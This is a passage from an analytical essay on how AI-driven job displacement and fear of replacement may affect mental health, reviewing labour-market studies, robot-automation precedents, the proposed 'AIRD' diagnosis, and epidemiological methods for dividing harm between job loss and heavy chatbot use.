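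Part of the disagreement comes from what each analysis measures. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now serves coffee is employed, so she doesn't add to the unemployment rate, but she is missing from the payroll of the bank that might have hired her. Household surveys also usually classify unemployed people by their last job. Someone who has never worked has no occupation in the data, so comparing unemployment between occupations can miss people who never found a first job. Fairlie and Wu also calculated a broader rate that included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher for graduates than the official one, but it still showed no significant increase in summer 2026.

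The comparison groups differ too. Many recent graduates become nurses or teachers, and their steady employment would dilute any effect on those who hoped to write software. The approach used by Yale's Budget Lab can also miss a concentrated effect. Its earlier analysis, summarised in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found that the mix of occupations across the whole labour market had stayed mostly stable since ChatGPT appeared. But young workers are such a small part of the workforce that their jobs could change a lot without changing the overall mix much.

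The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs is the gap between actual white-collar employment and what it would have been if it had kept growing as it did before the pandemic. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the gap is growth that never happened. The report says that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed to the gap.

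ADP's sample also contains too many large firms and too many exposed occupations. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percentage points behind their employment in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In a large government survey, the gap was only 2 points, with a confidence interval from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point advantage. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the survey weights its respondents. The national effect was probably smaller than the ADP figures suggest, at least up to 2024.

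Most of this evidence fits the view that AI has put few people out of work but may be making it harder for some to get hired. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says that researchers have found similar effects on hiring in Britain. California may be an exception, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates there among graduates in occupations exposed to AI. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) now tracks AI-related job loss in the state through unemployment insurance claims. These claims are a better record of layoffs than company announcements, but graduates who have never had a job usually can't file them.

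### Applying evidence from recessions and closures

Most studies of job loss and health follow people who had a steady job and lost it suddenly. The Danish and Pennsylvanian estimates are therefore a reasonable starting point for workers whose employer suddenly replaces their whole department with AI, but a poor guide for people who never got hired. Not starting a career might do less harm than losing one, because there is no sudden drop in income, but it might do more if it delays independence by years.

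Social selection can also play a larger role when hiring slows than when a plant closes. When employers have fewer vacancies, they choose among more applicants, and someone in the early stages of an illness may do badly at interviews. Psychosis also often begins in the early twenties. Researchers could easily find more mental illness among young people who seem to be out of work because of AI, even if being out of work made none of them ill.

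Many workers laid off in a recession return to the same kind of job when it ends. Jobs that AI takes over may not come back, so the car-plant and trade studies may be a better guide than studies of recessions. Kaymak's finding that people in exposed occupations take longer to find work is consistent with this. Long searches matter because the study of US mass layoffs linked male suicides to several months without work. But a 23-year-old programmer can change careers more easily than a man who has spent 25 years on an assembly line, and some less exposed occupations are hiring more young people.

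The workers are different as well. Many of the best studies of closures cover only men, often in manufacturing. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's data, 44% of women worked in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 32% of men. Women's suicide rates seem to respond less to recessions than men's do, so AI job losses might lead to fewer deaths. This is a guess, because recessions have often hit men's jobs harder and there is little research on women who lose office jobs. Office workers may have more savings than factory workers, but they may also have borrowed more against a salary they expected to keep.

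If millions of people lost work to AI, each of them might feel less ashamed than if only a few had. The link between unemployment and suicide was stronger in countries where being out of work is uncommon, which fits that idea. At 4% unemployment, however, a graduate who can't find a job will mostly see other people going to work. The risk per person could therefore fall as displacement spreads, even though the total harm grows.

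The economy may also be growing while people lose their jobs. In a recession, governments lose tax revenue just as more people need help. A country that produces more with fewer workers can better afford to support people who lose their jobs, but it may not do so.

Some of these differences make the old estimates too high and others make them too low, so we can't correct the estimates just by raising or lowering them. We can use the estimates for sudden job loss with a wide margin of error. But most of the AI effect found so far is on jobs that employers never offered, and we would have to assume that the estimates apply to those too.

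### Industrial robots as a precedent

Industrial robots are a closer match in one respect, because they replace workers while production continues. In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) studied automation and deaths among working-age Americans between 1993 and 2007. They compared places that relied to different degrees on industries that were about to adopt robots. A local recession could affect both robot purchases and deaths, so they used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, which local conditions in America are unlikely to have influenced.

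For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, there were about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and nearly four more per 100,000 women of that age. Drug overdoses, suicides, homicides and heart disease all contributed, but the pattern varied by age and sex. The study's design provides stronger evidence of causation than a simple comparison of places would, but it can't show whether the people who died had lost a job, had taken a pay cut or lived in a town with less money.

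Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, also found more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems in American areas with more exposure to robots. Workplace injuries fell in those areas because robots took over some dangerous tasks. In Germany, they found less physically demanding work and less disability where exposure increased, but no significant effect on mental health.

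The German result doesn't necessarily mean that robots were harmless there. The researchers followed changes in individual workers' exposure in Germany but compared areas in the United States. An area's death rate includes laid-off workers, their families and young people who never got a factory job, many of whom a study of workers can miss. Germany also has stronger employment protection and more generous support for unemployed people, and it had far fewer opioid deaths. Any of these differences could have weakened the effect. If the difference between the countries' results is real, the harm depends on what happens to workers after automation as well as on the technology.

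Robots are still an imperfect precedent for AI. They were used mainly in factories, so their effects were concentrated in particular towns, whereas office work is more widely spread. AI software does little to reduce physical strain, so the fall in injuries may have no equivalent in an office. A factory needs years to install robots, while an employer can give thousands of staff a new AI tool in a week. If AI reduces employment quickly, workers will have less time to retrain or retire than they did with robots.

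### A simulation to 2050

In *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement*, Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2025) built a model of the Australian economy to examine what could happen if displacement became much larger. They used a *system dynamics* model, which tracks quantities such as the number of people in work, how fast those quantities change and how they affect one another.

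The central concern is a vicious circle. Companies invest in AI and need fewer workers. People without work spend less, so companies sell less and need even fewer workers. New jobs can break the circle if they appear quickly enough.

In the simulation, a moderate rise in AI capital per worker could double labour underuse, which includes people who want more hours as well as those with no job. By mid-2050, disposable income per person would be 26% lower (95% interval 20.6% to 31.8%), and an index of consumption would be 21% lower. New jobs would have to appear at least 10.8 times as fast to prevent the loss of income. In the model, even very rapid job creation can't prevent consumption from falling once AI capital per worker passes a certain level.

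Results like these depend heavily on the rates that go into the model, because small differences build up over 25 years. In a hypothetical economy with 10 million jobs, where AI removes 4% of jobs every year, 8.8 million jobs are left after 25 years if new jobs appear at 3.5% a year, and 11.3 million if they appear at 4.5%. That one percentage point determines whether employment shrinks or grows, and nobody can predict the rate of job creation that precisely. The multiple of 10.8 may also make the situation sound worse than it is, because ten times a very low rate can still be a low rate.

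The fall in income also depends on who receives the proceeds of AI. If machines produce more than the workers they replace, total income doesn't have to fall. Most people's income will still fall if owners keep the gains and spend little of them, but it need not if taxes or wages spread the gains more widely. The published interval doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong about this part of the economy.

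The simulation is therefore more useful for showing how a downward spiral could start than for predicting one. Its main results cover only work, income and spending. Estimating suicides or overdoses from them would require multiplying an uncertain amount of job loss by a risk measured in different workers under different conditions.

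## Fear of being replaced by AI

A translator who has never used a chatbot and has as much work as ever may still lie awake because she expects AI to take her job. Her distress is anticipatory harm, which studies of chatbot use and studies of unemployment both miss.

Fear of being replaced by AI already seems far more common than displacement itself. *Psychological impacts of AI-induced job displacement among Indian IT professionals* (Sharma, Deb and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 68% of Indian white-collar workers feared that AI could automate their roles within five years. In the US payroll data, AI would have removed about 0.9% of jobs even if it had caused the whole employment shortfall among young workers.

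Fear of being replaced by AI could cause more depression than dismissal does if it affects many more people. Suppose 3,400 of a company's 10,000 employees fear replacement, and the company eventually dismisses 200. If the fear raises the risk of depression by half a percentage point, it adds 17 cases, compared with 10 from dismissal if that raises the risk by five percentage points.

Forecasts could cause distress even if they turn out to be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)* (McNamara and Thornton, 2025) mentions a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI may replace up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and a projection of 92 million jobs lost and 170 million gained. Someone who hears only about the losses may dread the future even if total employment grows.

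Gizmodo's *There's a New Term for Workers Freaking Out Over Being Replaced* argues that talk of job losses is taking a real toll, although there is little evidence of significant losses so far. But the research it cites for that toll, McNamara and Thornton's article, did not measure distress in any workers. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) describes a theory that people can learn to fear AI from the media or from seeing it harm others, as well as from their own experience. That is plausible, but none of the studies described here tests it, for instance by giving some people an alarming forecast and others a reassuring one.

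### Distress before a job ends

The best evidence that harm can begin before unemployment comes from research unrelated to AI. In *Unemployment and initiation of psychotropic medication*, Kaspersen, Pape and colleagues studied about 2.3 million Norwegians who had a job in 2004. They used prescription records from 2005 to 2010 to see when people first bought psychotropic drugs, such as antidepressants and sleeping pills. The antidepressant analysis covered the 34,111 people who both started taking antidepressants and had a spell of unemployment longer than 90 days.

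The researchers compared each person with themselves at earlier dates, a *case-crossover* design. If a woman first bought antidepressants in May 2009, they checked how close she was to a period of unemployment that month, and how close she had been in May of the three previous years. If job loss were linked to starting antidepressants, people would be more likely to be near a job loss in the month of purchase than in the same month of earlier years. First purchases peaked in the month before unemployment began. The table gives the odds ratios for that month, including those for some drugs that treat physical illness and pain.

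| First purchase of | Odds ratio in the month before unemployment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Antidepressants | 2.68 (2.39–3.01) |
| Sleeping pills and sedatives | 2.21 (1.97–2.48) |
| Anti-anxiety drugs | 2.18 (1.91–2.48) |
| Antipsychotics | 2.09 (1.76–2.48) |
| Opioid painkillers | 1.77 (1.66–1.89) |
| Heart and circulation drugs | 1.48 (1.32–1.66) |
| Diabetes drugs | 1.44 (1.10–1.89) |

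For antidepressants, the odds ratio over the whole period of unemployment was lower, at 1.68, and it returned almost to normal once the unemployment ended. Each person can make a first purchase only once, so people who started antidepressants before losing their jobs could not make a first purchase afterwards. The lower ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that waiting to lose a job is worse than being without one.

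Notice of dismissal probably explains much of the peak. Purchases had not increased six months before unemployment but began to rise about three months before, and Norwegian employers generally give one to three months' notice. However, Kaspersen and colleagues did not know when each person received notice, so they inferred its role from the timing.

Existing illness is harder to rule out. Comparing people with themselves in other years accounts for long-standing differences, such as a tendency to depression, but not for an illness that develops shortly before the job loss. A man might become depressed in March, start treatment in April, and lose or leave his job in May because he can no longer cope with it. The 90-day rule could add to the problem, because people who are depressed when they lose their jobs may take longer to find new ones and so be more likely to enter the study.

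Purchases of drugs for physical illness give a rough idea of how much this matters. Stress can worsen pain or raise blood pressure, but a few weeks of it are unlikely to cause diabetes. More likely, people under notice saw their doctors more often and were diagnosed with illnesses they already had, or poor health had contributed to their job loss. If these factors raised antidepressant purchases only as much as they raised purchases of heart drugs, they would explain less than a third of the increase in antidepressant purchases. But depression may lead to job loss more often than heart disease does, in which case they would explain more.

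Kaspersen and colleagues also cite a Swedish study in which workers at downsizing workplaces were more likely to buy antidepressants. As with plant closures, earlier illness is a less likely explanation, so the study supports the view that the threat of job loss causes some of the harm.

A worker under notice of dismissal knows that the job will end and roughly when, whereas someone with a general fear of AI may spend years waiting for a loss that never comes. We therefore can't apply the odds ratio of 2.68 to everyone who worries about AI. It is most relevant to people whose employer has told them that AI will take over their work. Vaguer fears may affect people earlier, which could partly explain why suicide rates rose before unemployment did in the 63-country study.

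### Workers who think AI could replace them

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied the fear itself in *Perceived risk of technological displacement and mental health among young workers*. They used answers from 1,532 workers aged 18 to 35 in the nationally representative 2023 Chinese Social Survey. The workers rated how likely AI, robots or automation were to replace their job on a scale from 1 to 5, and their psychological state on a scale from 1 to 10. About 34% rated the likelihood of replacement at 3 or more, and the average rating for psychological state was 8.2.

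For each step up in perceived risk, people rated their psychological state 0.102 points lower, after adjustment for factors such as income, education and physical health. This difference is small, at about 6% of a standard deviation. People who considered replacement completely possible would score about 0.4 points lower than those who considered it completely impossible. A single question about someone's psychological state can't show how many people had depression or an anxiety disorder.

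Before adjustment, the difference was twice as large. Adjusting for people's ratings of their own physical health makes sense if some people take a gloomy view of everything. But physical health could also be a mediator, if worry about AI keeps people awake and makes them feel worse. Poor mental health may also make people more pessimistic about their jobs. Yang and colleagues had answers from only one point in time, so they describe an association and not an effect.

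Expecting to become unemployed within six months accounted for about 37% of the association. This is consistent with fear of AI harming people by making their jobs feel less secure, although low mood could also affect both answers. The association was stronger among workers without higher education (0.163 points per step) than among those with it (0.049). Yang and colleagues suggest that less educated workers have fewer ways to adapt, but the difference could be due to chance.

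Sharma and colleagues give more detail about what people feel, but from a group that AI had already affected. They interviewed 24 IT workers, 12 men and 12 women, in four large Indian cities who had lost their jobs, gone a long time without a project or moved to less skilled work because of automation. The workers described shock, a loss of professional identity, a sense of betrayal by their employers and constant worry about whether anyone would need their skills again. Some had panic attacks, and many withdrew from friends and colleagues. Some took courses, while others drank or watched television for days.

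A panel of 20 experts reviewed the six themes the researchers drew from the interviews, and at least 85% endorsed each one. This agreement suggests that the themes are plausible. The interviews don't show how common such reactions are, because the researchers deliberately recruited people with this kind of experience, partly by asking participants to recommend others.

Most of this distress results from displacement, so it does not count as anticipatory harm. Many of the people interviewed had thought of losing a job to AI as a distant possibility until it happened. One developer had won an award a month before losing his or her job. If that is common, many people harmed by job loss will have suffered little from fear beforehand, while many who do suffer from that fear will keep their jobs.

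### Working in an occupation exposed to AI

Some people whose jobs AI could transform don't worry about it, and others worry with little reason, so studies of how exposed jobs are to AI don't measure workers' fear of being replaced.

Giuntella, König and Stella (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Workers’ Well-Being*, analysed about 166,000 yearly observations from a German survey that followed some 16,000 workers between 2000 and 2020. In 2020, workers reported how often they used certain digital systems, such as ones that process speech, text or images. The economists classed an occupation as exposed if its workers used these systems more than the median. They assigned each person to an occupation held before AI was common in Germany, so that AI could not have influenced the choice. They then compared how exposed and less exposed workers changed after 2015, when German companies began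 to adopt AI more quickly.

Life satisfaction fell by 0.04 standard deviations among workers exposed to AI relative to other workers, and job satisfaction fell by 0.05. The fall in life satisfaction was about 13% as large as the effect of being unemployed. Exposed workers were also 14% more likely to be very concerned about job security. But exposure had no significant effect on their general mental health, how often they felt anxious or whether they had been diagnosed with depression.

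The results may not hold for workers today. Only about 10% of German companies used AI in 2021, the data end before the release of ChatGPT, and the sample excluded people who had recently started their careers. The falls in satisfaction are also uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Wellbeing*, the Berlin School of Economics' summary of a later study by the same three economists, reports no negative effect on job satisfaction or mental health. It suggests that Germany's strong worker protections and gradual adoption of AI helped, but a study of one country can't show that workers elsewhere would have fared worse.

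Other studies measure how much workers use AI, and their results are mixed. In *AI and Stress*, Dang and Huynh (2026) found that Finnish workers who used AI were 4.4 percentage points more likely to report stress than similar workers who did not. In the United States, *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* found slightly higher life satisfaction among people who used AI for more tasks, about a tenth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of use. Neither result measures the harm from fear of replacement, because any effect of a worker's own use would belong to the interaction pathway.

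*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, tested whether AI at work lowered well-being by making people feel threatened. Exposure to AI was weakly linked to lower well-being, but the results did not support feeling threatened as the explanation. The measure of exposure included automated tracking and allocation of work, so the link might reflect monitoring or a loss of control more than fear of replacement.

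### A proposed diagnosis

McNamara and Thornton, a psychology student and a psychiatrist at the University of Florida, propose the name "artificial intelligence replacement dysfunction" (AIRD) for distress in people who face "the threat or reality" of losing work to AI. Its main feature is an intense and persistent fear of losing one's job or becoming obsolete, often severe enough to interfere with everyday life. Other possible symptoms include insomnia, paranoia, feelings of worthlessness and denial that AI matters. The definition covers both people who have lost their jobs and people who only expect to, so counting people with AIRD would not measure the harm from fear alone.

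Their article contains no data from patients. It cites research linking AI at work to anxiety and depression, and linking worry about automation to poor sleep, but these links do not show that AIRD is a separate condition. The University of Florida's *UF researchers identify mental health effects of AI-driven job insecurity* (2026) says that AIRD is not a diagnosis in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, the standard American guide to mental disorders, and that McNamara is looking for a research project to collect formal data.

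McNamara and Thornton offer a screening questionnaire, which they say still needs validation. People rate five statements from 0 to 4, and a total of 10 or more may call for further assessment. None of the statements is about sleep or the ability to function. If the translator's clients have begun switching to AI, she might give a 4 to worrying that AI will replace her and another 4 to feeling that her skills are becoming obsolete, and she could be right about both. If she also has some trouble imagining a meaningful future in her career, she could reach 10 while sleeping well and working normally.

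The obvious objection to the label is that it treats a realistic worry as an illness. Jo regards anxiety about AI as a stress response, not a diagnosis, and notes that worry about keeping up can motivate people to learn new skills. Jo thinks clinicians should distinguish fears that reflect real risks from fears persistently out of proportion to the threat. This is sensible but hard, because economists disagree about the threat, and a psychiatrist can't easily tell whether a young programmer is overestimating the chance of losing work to AI.

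A diagnosis may also shift attention from employers' decisions to the worker's reaction. McNamara and Thornton recommend presenting change to patients as "a personal choice rather than an external imposition", which would mislead someone whose employer is about to replace her. But they call such fears legitimate and urge clinicians to work with employers, unions and policymakers as well as patients.

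They reply, convincingly, that the distress "is genuine and deserves therapeutic attention" even when it does not amount to a mental disorder. Someone who has barely slept for a month needs help whether or not AI will take her job, just as a doctor can treat a widow's insomnia without regarding her grief as a mistake. Clinicians can also judge how badly a patient is sleeping more easily than they can predict what will happen to her occupation.

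But this is a reason to treat the distress, not to create a new diagnosis. Psychiatrists can already diagnose an adjustment disorder when someone reacts to an identifiable source of stress with severe distress or trouble functioning. A new name might remind clinicians to ask about AI and work, though they could ask without one. It would be more useful if people with AIRD recovered differently from others who fear for their jobs, or needed different treatment, but McNamara and Thornton have no data on either.

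## Dividing the harm when one person meets both causes

A patient who fears that AI will replace her may already have lost one job and be spending her nights talking to a chatbot. If she becomes ill, the job loss and the chatbot use could both have contributed, and one may have led to the other. Epidemiologists have methods for dividing harm between two causes, but the results differ because the methods define each cause's contribution differently. Hardly anyone has yet collected the data on AI that these methods require.

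### Which came first

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, said he had seen a dozen people hospitalized after "losing touch with reality because of AI" (Dupré, *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*). In an essay for Business Insider, he wrote that AI was not the only factor for his patients: "Maybe they had lost a job", or had recently used alcohol or stimulants, or had a mood disorder. Glover quotes the essay in *Is ChatGPT Messing With Your Mind?* but attributes it to a reporter.

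That "maybe" is weak evidence, because Sakata did not say how many of the patients had lost work or whether they used chatbots more afterwards. They plausibly did, since someone without a job has more free time and fewer colleagues to talk to, and may already have a chatbot open to write applications. But a person who used AI mainly at work may use it less after a layoff. None of the studies described here measures how job loss changes chatbot use. The change in personal use probably matters most, since Perlis and colleagues found that depression was linked to personal use and not to use at work.

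Chatbot use can also come before job loss. Futurism describes a man named Thomas who began asking chatbots for advice and, within four months, had lost his job as a funeral director, emptied his savings and started living in a van. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 31 of the 185 reports (16.8%) mentioned job loss. The form for relatives and friends listed it among the harms they could tick, and asked only once when "this" had happened. A relative who saw delusions and job loss at about the same time might tick the box even if the employer had been cutting staff anyway. The reports also rarely make clear whether the person had a job to begin with, so raters could record employment status for only 53 people, 47 of whom were employed.

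Sometimes job loss and chatbot use contribute to each other. Imagine a designer whose firm hands half its design work to AI in January. She worries, sleeps badly and starts talking to a chatbot until three in the morning. By April she is missing deadlines, and in May the firm chooses her to be laid off. In July she becomes delusional. Her job loss counts as displacement because AI took over the work, but her chatbot use helped determine who was laid off. If she had slept well, the firm would probably have dismissed a colleague instead, and the number of jobs lost would have been the same.

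The early stages of a psychotic illness can also lead to both the job loss and the chatbot use, so one may not have caused the other.

### Four rates

An invented example shows how two causes can combine. The table gives the number of new cases of a serious mental illness per 100,000 people each year. We assume for now that job loss and heavy chatbot use cause all of the differences.

| | Kept job | Lost job |
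|---|---|---|
| No heavy chatbot use | 10 | 20 |
| Heavy chatbot use | 12 | 40 |

Heavy use alone adds 2 cases to the 10 that would occur anyway, and job loss alone adds 10. If the two effects simply added up, people with both would have 22 cases. They have 40, and the other 18 come from causal interaction:

40 − 20 − 12 + 10 = 18.

The 30 excess cases among people with both causes therefore consist of 2 from heavy use alone, 10 from job loss alone and 18 from the combination. If neither cause ever protects anyone, at least 18 people per 100,000 became ill only because they had both. The number could be as high as 20, because up to 2 people might have become ill from either cause alone, and the calculation subtracts them twice, once in the 2 and once in the 10.

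Whether two causes interact depends on whether their effects are added or multiplied. In the example, the relative risk is 1.2 for heavy use alone, 2 for job loss alone and 4 for both. If people with both had 24 cases instead, the relative risks would multiply exactly (1.2 × 2 = 2.4), and a researcher using ratios would report no interaction. That is still two more cases than adding the separate effects would give. Addition is better for planning prevention because it shows the difference in the number of people affected.

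Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. Here, heavy use adds 2 cases per 100,000 among people with jobs and 20 per 100,000 among people who have lost them. If 5% of people have lost their jobs, making everyone a heavy user would add an average of 2.9 cases per 100,000. If 30% have, it would add 7.4. The average harm from heavy use would be about two and a half times as large, even with no change in the software. The findings of a study that showed little harm in a year of low unemployment might therefore not hold after mass job loss.

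The two causes together could also do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. A chatbot might keep a lonely, newly unemployed person company or help her find work. Suppose people with both causes had only 16 cases. The causal interaction would then be 16 − 20 − 12 + 10 = −6, and taking the chatbot away from them would add 4 cases. Nobody has measured the four rates for any outcome, so the direction of the causal interaction is unknown. The trials of companion chatbots do not show it either, because they did not compare people who had lost work with people who had not.

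### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Among people with both causes, there were 40 cases. If they had kept their jobs, there would have been 12 cases, so preventing job loss would prevent 28, or 70%. If they had not used chatbots heavily, there would have been 20, so preventing heavy use would prevent 20, or 50%. The shares add up to 120%, but preventing both causes would prevent only 30 cases, or 75%. The sum is too large because both shares include the 18 cases that needed both causes.

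Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, give a similar example with smoking and asbestos. Of 35 hypothetical cases, 21 needed both exposures. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases, and removing asbestos would prevent 25. Pearce and Greenland add the two shares to get 147%, but they miscalculate 25 of 35 as 61%. It is 71%, which makes the total 157%.

The shares of cases attributed to job loss and to chatbot use can correctly add up to more than 100%, because one case can have several causes and removing any of them may be enough to prevent it. So even if job loss accounts for 70% of cases, chatbots may account for more than 30%.

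One way to make the shares add up is to remove the causes one at a time and credit each with the further cases its removal prevents. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* defines such measures for any number of risk factors. Each cause's share depends on the order of removal, as the table shows for the invented example.

| Rule for dividing the 30 excess cases | Job loss | Heavy use | Both together |
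|---|---|---|---|
| Remove job loss first, then heavy use | 28 | 2 | – |
| Remove heavy use first, then job loss | 10 | 20 | – |
| Average the two orders | 19 | 11 | – |
| Count joint cases separately | 10 | 2 | 18 |

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* uses the approach in the last row. It assigns "causal pie weights" to each combination of causes so that the weights add up to 100%. Of the 40 cases here, 25% would have occurred anyway, 25% come from job loss alone, 5% from heavy use alone and 45% from the two together.

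The last row is the most informative because it counts the joint cases separately instead of assigning them to one cause. A court dividing damages between an employer and a chatbot company might need a single figure for each, and could reasonably average the results of the two orders. That would be a convention about fairness, since no amount of data could show that 19 and 11 are the true contributions.

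All these methods can also miss people who become ill sooner than they otherwise would have. For example, a man might have a first psychotic episode at 26 because of heavy chatbot use, when he would otherwise have had it at 30. A study that follows people from age 20 to 35 would count him as a case either way, so the chatbot would appear to have had no effect, even though he lost four healthy years. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that standard attributable fractions usually underestimate the harm by an unknown amount for this reason. That could matter a good deal for psychosis, because chatbots seem to worsen an emerging illness more often than they start a new one.

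### When job loss changes chatbot use

So far the example has treated job loss and heavy use as separate events. Now suppose job loss raises the share of heavy users from 10% to 30%. Heavy use is then a mediator, meaning that job loss causes some of its harm by increasing heavy use. The four rates stay the same.

If everyone keeps their job, there are 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2 cases per 100,000. If everyone loses their job, there are 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26.0. The *total effect* of job loss is the difference, 15.8 cases per 100,000.

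If people lost their jobs but used chatbots only as much as they would have while employed, heavy use would stay at 10% and there would be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22.0 cases. The direct effect of job loss is the increase from 10.2 to 22.0, or 11.8 cases. The rest of the total effect, the increase from 22.0 to 26.0, comes through changed chatbot use and is 4.0 cases.

Let Y(j, u) be a person's outcome if we set job loss to j and heavy chatbot use to u, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Let U(j) be the use the person would choose if job loss were set to j, and let E mean the average over everyone.

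| Quantity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, U(1))] − E[Y(0, U(0))] | 15.8 |
| Controlled direct effect, nobody a heavy user | E[Y(1, 0)] − E[Y(0, 0)] | 10.0 |
| Controlled direct effect, everyone a heavy user | E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 1)] | 28.0 |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, U(0))] − E[Y(0, U(0))] | 11.8 |
| Natural indirect effect, as Pearl defines it | E[Y(0, U(1))] − E[Y(0, U(0))] | 0.4 |
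| Total indirect effect | E[Y(1, U(1))] − E[Y(1, U(0))] | 4.0 |

A *controlled direct effect* is the effect of job loss when everyone's chatbot use is fixed at the same level. A *natural direct effect* is the effect of job loss when each person keeps the chatbot use they would have had if they had kept their job, so use varies from person to person. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the difference with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin needs the drug's controlled direct effects with and without aspirin. A manufacturer hoping to eliminate the headaches needs the natural direct effect, because some patients will still take aspirin for other reasons.

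The controlled direct effect of job loss, 10.0, is the harm it would still cause if nobody used chatbots heavily. The natural direct effect, 11.8, is the harm it would still cause if layoffs no longer led people to heavier use but those who were already heavy users continued. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding chatbot use constant blocks the indirect route, and the example has no other variable that could be held constant to block the direct one.

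A *natural indirect effect* is the effect of changing people's chatbot use to what it would be after a job loss, without changing their job status. In Pearl's version, everyone still has their job, so heavy use rises from 10% to 30% among people for whom it is not very dangerous, and this causes only 0.4 cases. The same rise among people who have lost their jobs causes 4.0 cases, and researchers often call this larger quantity the natural indirect effect too. *Causal mediation analysis*, for example, divides the total effect of 15.8 cases into a natural direct effect of 11.8 and a natural indirect effect, which must therefore be 4.0. Depending on the definition, changed chatbot use accounts for either 3% or 25% of the harm from job loss.

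The gap between 0.4 and 4.0 is causal interaction, which a *four-way decomposition* shows separately. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* describes the four parts and applies the method to exercise and Parkinson's disease.

| Part of the total effect | Calculation | Cases | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 20 − 10 | 10.0 | Job loss without heavy use |
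| Reference interaction | 18 × 0.1 | 1.8 | Job loss among people who would be heavy users anyway |
| Mediated interaction | 18 × (0.3 − 0.1) | 3.6 | Job loss combined with the heavy use it led to |
| Pure indirect effect | 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) | 0.4 | The heavy use alone |

The other quantities are sums of these parts. The natural direct effect is 10.0 + 1.8 = 11.8, and the total indirect effect is 3.6 + 0.4 = 4.0. If nobody used chatbots heavily, the effect of job loss would fall by 5.8 cases, or 37%. This is more than the 4.0 cases that result from changes in chatbot use after job loss, because it also includes cases among people who were heavy users before they lost their jobs.

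### What the division assumes

Estimating the controlled direct effect from real data requires assuming that the study has accounted for everything that affects both job loss and illness, and for everything that affects both chatbot use and illness. An early, undiagnosed illness could violate both assumptions. Estimating the other three parts also requires accounting for everything that affects both job loss and chatbot use. For example, people who work in technology may use AI more and face more layoffs.

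Dividing the harm also requires assuming that job loss doesn't cause anything that affects both chatbot use and illness. That is probably false here, because a layoff often leads to debt, which can keep someone up at night with a chatbot and also make them depressed. Debt is then part of both the direct route from job loss to illness and the route through chatbot use, so the two routes can't be cleanly separated. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states the general rule, which researchers call the recanting witness criterion. Measuring the debt doesn't solve the problem. A study could instead treat debt and chatbot use as a joint mediator, but then it wouldn't show how much of the harm involved chatbots.

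Randomisation would not fully solve the problem. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that randomly assigning only the exposure cannot separate its direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. When the exposure and the mediator interact, randomly assigning both is still not enough.

The invented example shows why. Suppose that the 10% of people who would be heavy users even in work are especially vulnerable and would have 60 cases per 100,000 after losing their jobs, while the 20% who become heavy users only because of job loss would have 30. Together they still average 40, so every rate in the original table is unchanged. But heavy use now raises that second group's rate from 20 to 30, which accounts for 2.0 cases per 100,000 across the population instead of 4.0, and the direct effect becomes 13.8 instead of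 11.8. To tell the two versions apart, a researcher would have to know how much each unemployed person would use a chatbot if they still had their job, which can't be observed while they are unemployed.

Naimi et al. (2014) criticise natural effects partly because they combine a person's outcome in one world with their behaviour in another. This is a good reason to prefer questions about things a person or institution could do. Robins and Greenland point out that a trial can still estimate how much of the harm we would prevent by controlling the mediator. Here that is 5.8 of the 15.8 cases in both versions of the example.

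### Why the standard methods fit AI badly

These methods usually assume that one person's exposure doesn't affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call a breach of this assumption *interference*. Researchers can reasonably ignore interference when studying a blood pressure pill, but in the labour-market pathway the harm comes almost entirely from other people's use of AI. A translator who never uses AI can lose all her clients because they use it.

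Suppose that 100 translators all had enough work before AI. Fifty now use it, and 45 of them have kept their clients. Of the 50 who don't use it, only 15 have kept theirs. A study comparing the two groups would find that 10% of users and 70% of non-users lost their work. This difference could mean that using AI protects an individual translator, given what everyone else is doing, but it doesn't show that AI protects the profession, in which 40 people have lost work that they would still have if nobody had adopted it. A comparison between individuals can measure only the effect of one person's use, not the effect of everyone's use.

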